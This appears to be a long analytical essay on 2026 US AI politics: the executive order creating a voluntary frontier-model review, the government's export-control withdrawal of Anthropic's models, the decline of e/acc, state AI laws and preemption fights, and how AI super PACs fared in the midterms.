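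Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May with the heads of AI companies around him, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. Axios reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening, and one of its sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios concluded that "the accelerationists have won out" for now. Sacks no longer held his official post by then, according to Fortune (2026), but he had attended briefings on the order that week.

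It took twelve days for that to go out of date. On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review that works roughly as follows:

1. The government develops a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
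3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get it early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create any mandatory licence or approval. The draft that Trump refused to sign had contained the same guarantee, as Tech Policy Press noted, but would have let the government see models for up to 90 days. The accelerationists' lobbying in May therefore shortened the review, though they had wanted no review at all. Sacks tried to present the order as a win, while Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, called it "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Ball and credits the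 order to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Within ten days the government went far beyond what the order allowed for and restricted access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public on 9 June. CAISI had reportedly tested it beforehand and raised no objection. Then researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in software code, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned this on a call with officials. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* describes what followed. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and an independent security expert agreed. Trump then approved export controls that barred foreigners from using the models. Commerce Secretary Howard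 Lutnick reportedly answered "That's the point" when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the controls meant the company could not offer the model at all.

Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners, so on 12 June it cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 18 days later, after the company built a better system for blocking such requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In the meantime, the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, GPT-5.6. Officials wanted to approve each early customer individually, according to MTS Live's technology newsletter *6/25*. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI case as evidence that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic. That is largely right, though officials were irritated that Anthropic had given a South Korean company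 access to Mythos without telling them, which may well explain why they treated it more harshly.

A government that chooses which customers may use a company's best model is much closer to Andreessen's "government cocoon" than anything Biden did in public. Officials completed the review framework in August, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to three sources cited by Techdirt. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* described both sides of the regulation debate as united against the framework. Some of it could reasonably be kept secret, since companies could train a model to score well on tests they had already seen, but startups can't follow a standard they aren't allowed to read.

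### How the accelerationists reacted

In late June, Sacks wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to choose a pro-innovation strategy for winning the AI race. He warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His strongest point was that the restrictions applied only to American companies. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best US models on cybersecurity, so withholding an American model might deprive defenders of it while doing little to stop attackers.

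In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball made the economic case that AI companies earn back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. He wrote that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred companies that the government approves. Ball had by then taken a job at OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the matter, but he had criticised the June order before news of the job came out.

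Andreessen was far less direct. He had once argued, in a line quoted by Transformer, that AI regulation would bring a worse tyranny than any Communist or Fascist of the last century had dreamed of. Coinlive described an ironic post from around the time of the Fable directive in which he joked that today's AI regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, then presented the case for regulation as a case for a large new compliance industry. By that account, he argued both sides without reaching a single conclusion. Masnick wrote in Techdirt on 29 June that there were only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz, which he took as further support for his view that they had only wanted access. That is a little unfair given Andreessen's post, and the two may have kept quiet because they thought private lobbying would work better. Still, Andreessen had told millions of Rogan's listeners what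 officials supposedly said in a private meeting, yet he responded with an ironic post when Trump's officials actually withdrew a model from the market.

The firm also adapted that month by hiring Anne Neuberger, a national security official under Biden, as its first head of global affairs. Sacks had treated Anthropic's hiring of Biden's staff as grounds for suspicion, and by the same reasoning a16z would be suspect too.

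### Why the White House changed course

A popular explanation among accelerationists is that the AI companies brought this on themselves by spending years warning that their products might be catastrophic and asking for regulation, until the White House took them at their word. The warnings probably did prepare officials to take Mythos seriously, and Anthropic itself had treated the model as too dangerous for general release. But the sequence of events doesn't suggest that the companies were directing policy, and they had neither asked for nor wanted the result. Amazon raised the alarm about Fable, while Anthropic tried to calm officials down. OpenAI complied with the request to delay GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its policy proposal, published in early June, would have made government testing mandatory without giving the government power to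 "approve or block" a release.

Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, blames the lack of rules. The publication's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that legislators acted too slowly and that figures in the administration kept dismissing regulation, so officials decided by "vibes" when a crisis arrived. The Fable affair fits this account very well: a 90-minute deadline, a trade law used to withdraw a product, and no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) has to be. Anthropic and the government began to work out such a measure only after the model was offline.

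Officials lacked a process because the administration had repealed one system the previous year and put nothing binding in its place, not because of the lobbying in May. If Trump had signed on 21 May with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on 20 July, still more than a month too late for Fable. Even Biden's order would have helped only somewhat, because it gave the government information about tests but no standard for deciding on a release. CAISI had tested Fable before its release, but officials had no rule for when they could change their minds.

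Hashim's other explanation is that the models themselves forced the change. He argues that opponents of regulation had assumed AI would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that Mythos proved them wrong. The timing supports him, since Trump's instincts about regulation had not changed since 2025, and the obvious new fact in 2026 was a model that could find serious flaws in the software that governments and banks depend on. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, as one would expect if Mythos prompted it. A White House that had adopted the safety movement's general view would have covered biological weapons as well.

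Hashim overstates the case by calling the change inevitable. Trump already knew about Mythos when he refused to sign the order on 21 May, and no comparable new model appeared before he signed it on 2 June. In the meantime, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had revived the order, and Sacks had already given up his post. In *Trump’s AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz also points to staff turnover and turf battles. Most plausibly, the models made some response very likely, the people around Trump determined its timing and strength, and the lack of rules made it chaotic. The accelerationists could influence who advised Trump and what rules existed, but they could influence what Mythos was able to do only by slowing AI down.

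These events did not make the safety movement the winner. MTS Live argued that the GPT-5.6 decision was not a win for safety, because companies that cannot release their best models may keep improving them in private, where outsiders learn nothing about their faults. The official review is also voluntary and leaves open what happens to a model that fails. But 2026 showed that the accelerationists had little protection, because they had won by persuading a president whom others could also persuade.

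### Whether e/acc won or failed

By 2026 the e/acc movement had largely disappeared from view. Few people in technology still put the label in their profiles, and writers disagree about why. Some think it faded because it won. In their view, e/acc was only ever a demand that government leave builders alone, so its followers had little reason to keep campaigning once the government agreed. Others say that AI became ordinary and then unpopular, so believing in it no longer marked anyone out as a rebel. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* takes the harshest view, that the accelerationists defeated themselves by backing a president who then held AI back.

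The timing counts against 404 Media's version as an explanation for e/acc's fading. Asparouhova already thought in early 2025 that the label had peaked the year before, so a policy reversal in June 2026 cannot have caused its decline. The timing also counts against the first theory, that e/acc went quiet because it was satisfied. If that were so, it should have come back in the summer of 2026, when the government was doing what its founders had always feared. Instead, the loudest objections came from Sacks, Ball, investors and chief executives, who argued about China, data centres and the value of AI companies. Hardly anyone mentioned the thermodynamics on which e/acc had based its philosophy. The demand for speed continued without that philosophy, and it now came from people with companies to run and money to spend on elections.

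## Victory as law and votes: federal preemption and the 2026 midterms

By 2024 the states were writing their own AI laws, which no president could revoke. The first to alarm a16z was SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and keep the ability to shut it down. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to serious harm.

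a16z lobbied against the bill, and several of its partners campaigned against it in public. Almost no startup spends $100 million on a model, so the firm's best argument concerned the models that startups borrow. Many of them build on free models from giants such as Meta, which might stop releasing them if it had to answer for what strangers did with its work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he thought it too broad and feared it would stifle innovation, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He also objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is a reason to write a different law rather than none.

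California had a different law within a year. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and much smaller penalties. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting rules and fines. Both laws regulate how companies develop AI, not only how people use it, so a16z had lost on its central principle in two of the biggest states.

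### The case for one federal rule

The AI industry wants federal law to preempt state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge. If complying with one state's AI law cost $100,000 in legal work, complying with ten laws different enough to need separate work would cost $1 million. Microsoft could easily afford that, but a startup that had raised $5 million would spend a fifth of its money on compliance.

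This is a good argument against laws like Colorado's, which reaches small companies that sell hiring software, but a poor one against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hochul's changes also brought New York's rules close to California's, so a company can do much of the compliance work for both states once.

a16z also makes a constitutional argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade far more than its own residents benefit. The firm's lawyers say many state AI bills do exactly this, because a developer can't build a separate model for each state and so the strictest state ends up governing everyone. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cramped pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected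 were elsewhere. If a16z were confident that judges would strike down state AI laws, it would have much less need of Congress.

The strongest reply is that if Congress stops the states from regulating AI development and passes no rules of its own, nobody regulates it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who helps lead his party's work on AI, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Even Brad Carson, who runs the main political group on the safety side, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what the states should get in exchange.

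### Four attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen backed this moratorium, which offered the states no federal safety rules in return. Some Republicans opposed it because they wanted to keep their own states' laws protecting children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That count exaggerates the opposition. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and senators who supported the moratorium, including its sponsor Ted Cruz, voted to drop it because they didn't have the votes to keep it.

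Republicans tried again that autumn and considered attaching a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Gizmodo reported, and a super PAC network that Andreessen helped fund spent millions campaigning against state AI laws. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too.

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list, and asked two federal agencies to look for ways to override state rules with their own. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. That month a16z published its own outline for such a law, which combined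 federal disclosure rules for model developers with state enforcement against harmful conduct.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, but a lawsuit can if a judge agrees, and so can an agency if Congress has already given it the power to make rules on the subject. A threat to withhold money can make a state back down, but only where Congress has let the president attach such a condition to the money. Until one of these methods succeeds, a company that ignores SB 53 is breaking California law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Colorado's law has become the test case in court.

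The White House also pressured Republican state legislators. It pressed Doug Fiefia of Utah to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead made the AI industry's money a campaign issue, won his June race for the state senate and promised to carry on, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)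 reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Republican leaders kept trying, and in July Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

As of early December 2026, there is still no federal law that overrides state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress: Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the licensing a16z has fought since 2023. None of the three has passed, and Trump could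 veto any of them.

The proposed terms for federal preemption have become steadily worse for a16z. In 2025 its allies asked for ten years without state AI rules and offered nothing in return. A year later the offer was three years without state rules in exchange for audits, which the firm also opposes. The leading proposals now would create new federal powers and leave the stricter state laws in place.

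### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a month after the 99 to 1 vote, a16z and its allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs meant to elect a friendlier Congress. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other donors included the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It funds Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

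The founders copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z also funds. Fairshake raised a very large sum for the 2024 elections and spent it opposing candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. It took credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of crypto, lost his Senate seat in Ohio, and within a year Congress had passed a law the industry wanted. The method depends on fear, since most politicians are never attacked but all of them have to weigh that risk before sponsoring a bill.

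The safety side built a rival network, Public First, which also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Even with that condition, a group that gets $20 million for public education can still spend more of its other money on campaigns. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and most of its donors are secret. Another group, Innovation Council Action, had Sacks's backing and planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

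Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group spent just over $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who received 39% of the vote.

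But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner was another. It told CNBC that it supports the RAISE Act in its final, weaker form, and that it opposed Bores over the tougher version he had wanted. That position is consistent with a16z's programme, though it is odd to spend $8 million on that dispute after Hochul had already settled it.

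Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that the attacks had backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before they began and lost by a few thousand votes. The attacks did make him famous, but Calvin is on the other side of this fight, and Bores also had at least $15 million of help, far more than most assemblymen get. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nobody can tell from one race what effect $8 million of advertising had.

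### How a win rate misleads

By early July, candidates supported by Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided, or 96%, and two more had yet to face voters. Public First, which wanted nearly the opposite policy, had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan. Groups with opposed aims can both win almost everywhere if they mostly support candidates who would win anyway.

Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, and separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. A group whose money had no effect would have won 83 of the 92 races, or 90%, if it had backed the same favourites and won half of the competitive races. By that comparison,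 Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending produced one additional win.

The coin toss is a rough standard, since a group might choose races where its candidate is slightly behind. But it shows that a 92% win rate is almost no evidence about whether the money worked.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November general election, mainly in safe seats, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table shows seven notable races in which one or both AI networks spent, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

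| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | – | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
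| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

Leading the Future won one of its four races, and about 95% of the money it put into them went to losing candidates. The South Carolina figure includes money from an allied group that supports data centres. White puts the AI money there at $4.1 million, which hardly changes the percentage. If Leading the Future had also backed 30 candidates in safe seats and all of them had won, it could advertise a record of 31 out of 34, or 91%, without having done any better in the competitive races.

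Four races are too few to prove that the money was useless, since a coin tossed four times lands heads at most once almost a third of the time. Buckhout and Graham also won their party's nomination with the group's help before losing in November, so some of the spending worked at first.

### What the group made of it

Leading the Future judged itself a success during the primaries. In April it claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success" had allowed it to expand. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) quoted its spokesman Jesse Hunt in July on building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Its co-founder Josh Vlasto was more subdued when asked about Bores' defeat, saying only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.

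Hunt's phrase is the best defence of the safe-seat strategy. A congressman from a safe district has the same vote on preemption as one who barely won, and he may remember who sent money. But the method, copied from Fairshake, is supposed to work by making politicians afraid, and he has little reason to fear losing money he didn't need to win.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the largest donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That boast is hard to accept, because two of the three Republicans in the table that Public First backed also lost.

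### A wave, data centres or AI policy

Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, and in the seventh, Nebraska, a Republican beat an independent. Leading the Future's only winner was a Democrat, and he beat a Republican whom the safety side had spent more to support. Democrats also won nationally, taking control of both houses of Congress and flipping an Indiana House seat that Trump had carried by about 17 points in 2024, as Gillespie (2026) notes in *Thoughts on Election Day and the Paths Forward*. Fairshake lost most of its close general election races too, including one in which $64 million of crypto money was spent to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

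Anger at data centres probably made things worse for some candidates. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 points in a state Trump had carried by about 18. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits such anger with helping Democrats win. Its effect in South Carolina is hard to measure, since the swing there was not obviously larger than in Indiana.

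People who vote against a data centre are usually thinking about electricity bills, water and noise, so the ballot measures don't show support for testing frontier models. They are still a serious defeat for accelerationists. While SB 53 requires companies to publish documents, which need not delay a model, a county that refuses a data centre takes away some of the computing power needed for faster AI.

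Little evidence suggests that AI policy itself decided many votes. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The ads often avoided the subject. In Texas, American Mission supported a congressional candidate with a commercial that never mentioned AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). A candidate who wins after such a commercial has no mandate from voters to override state AI laws.

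Polling on AI is bad for the accelerationists. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. On the pace of development, which is almost exactly the question that divides the two camps, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

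A well-funded group can still get its way against public opinion this lopsided when voters rank the issue 29th. Crypto won in Congress largely because few people outside the industry were paying attention. Leading the Future needed the same inattention, but it lost much of it by spending $8 million against an unknown assemblyman, which made him the most famous supporter of AI regulation in the country.
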